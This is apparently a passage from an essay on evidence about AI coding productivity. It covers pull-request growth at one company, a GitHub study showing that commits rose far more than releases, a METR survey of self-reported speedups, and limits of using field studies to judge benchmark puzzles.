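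The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Both signs are reassuring, but they don't show how useful the code was or whether it will be hard to maintain.

The company also adopted three new Claude models during the study, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many people considered major advances in coding. Developers who used AI gained no more than other developers after any of these releases. This is weak evidence about whether better benchmark scores matter at work, because few developers were still working without AI by then. The method misses any improvement that reached everyone at once, and the records don't show which model a developer was using.

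The way the company organized reviews affected the result. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company kept up mainly by handing reviews to AI. A company that used the same models but required a person to read every change might have merged far fewer pull requests.

### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined a similar bottleneck across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who may be using AI privately, but other changes between the two years could affect the result. The researchers found no such effect when they applied the method to coding tools without AI.

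For developers who used all three kinds of tool they studied (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), the estimated increases were:

| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human work that AI hasn't replaced, such as reviewing changes and deciding when to release them. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights gives

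output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If X rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

On this account, a much better coding model would hardly increase the number of releases until people could review faster or AI took over more of the reviewing. But the model's own weaknesses could produce the same pattern, because developers will have less worth releasing if much of the extra code is poor or unnecessary. A team might also put more improvements into each release instead of releasing more often.

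In data from four app stores, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were bad or people hadn't found them.

### What developers and agent builders report

Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need.

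Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

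Surveys of people who build agents have a different selection problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots. It reports that successful deployments are scarce. A sample of agents that reached real users can show how teams get agents to work, but not how often teams try and give up.

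*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) surveyed 80 people who build agents for software engineering and asked them to rate working practices from "very ineffective" to "essential". These ratings are opinions, and one builder may be judging a much easier job than another. A company that picks a model because its staff or other builders like it is also relying on opinions that nobody has shown to predict performance.

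### Why field results can't condemn puzzle tests

In these studies, models that do very well on tests often help people only a little. But most of the studies compare using AI with using no AI, rather than comparing one model with another. Puzzle scores could exaggerate the benefit of every model and still show which one to choose.

Several things change at once in real use. During He and colleagues' study, the company changed its models and coding tools, its developers gained experience, and AI took over much of the reviewing. If output had stayed flat, any of these could have been the reason. Models also go out of date before the results appear, as they did in the Oxford trial.

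A better study would randomly assign people to models with different puzzle scores, give everyone the same tools, and measure the quality of their work. Merali's experiment comes close, but it ranks models by training compute and release date rather than puzzle score. Adding puzzle scores would be simple, though with 13 models only a correlation above about 0.55 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

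That experiment also suggests that a poor result wouldn't necessarily be due to the puzzles. Even the grades the models earned on the same tasks didn't predict the quality of people's work with them. If people's habits keep the final quality the same whichever model they use, neither a realistic test nor a logic puzzle will predict it.
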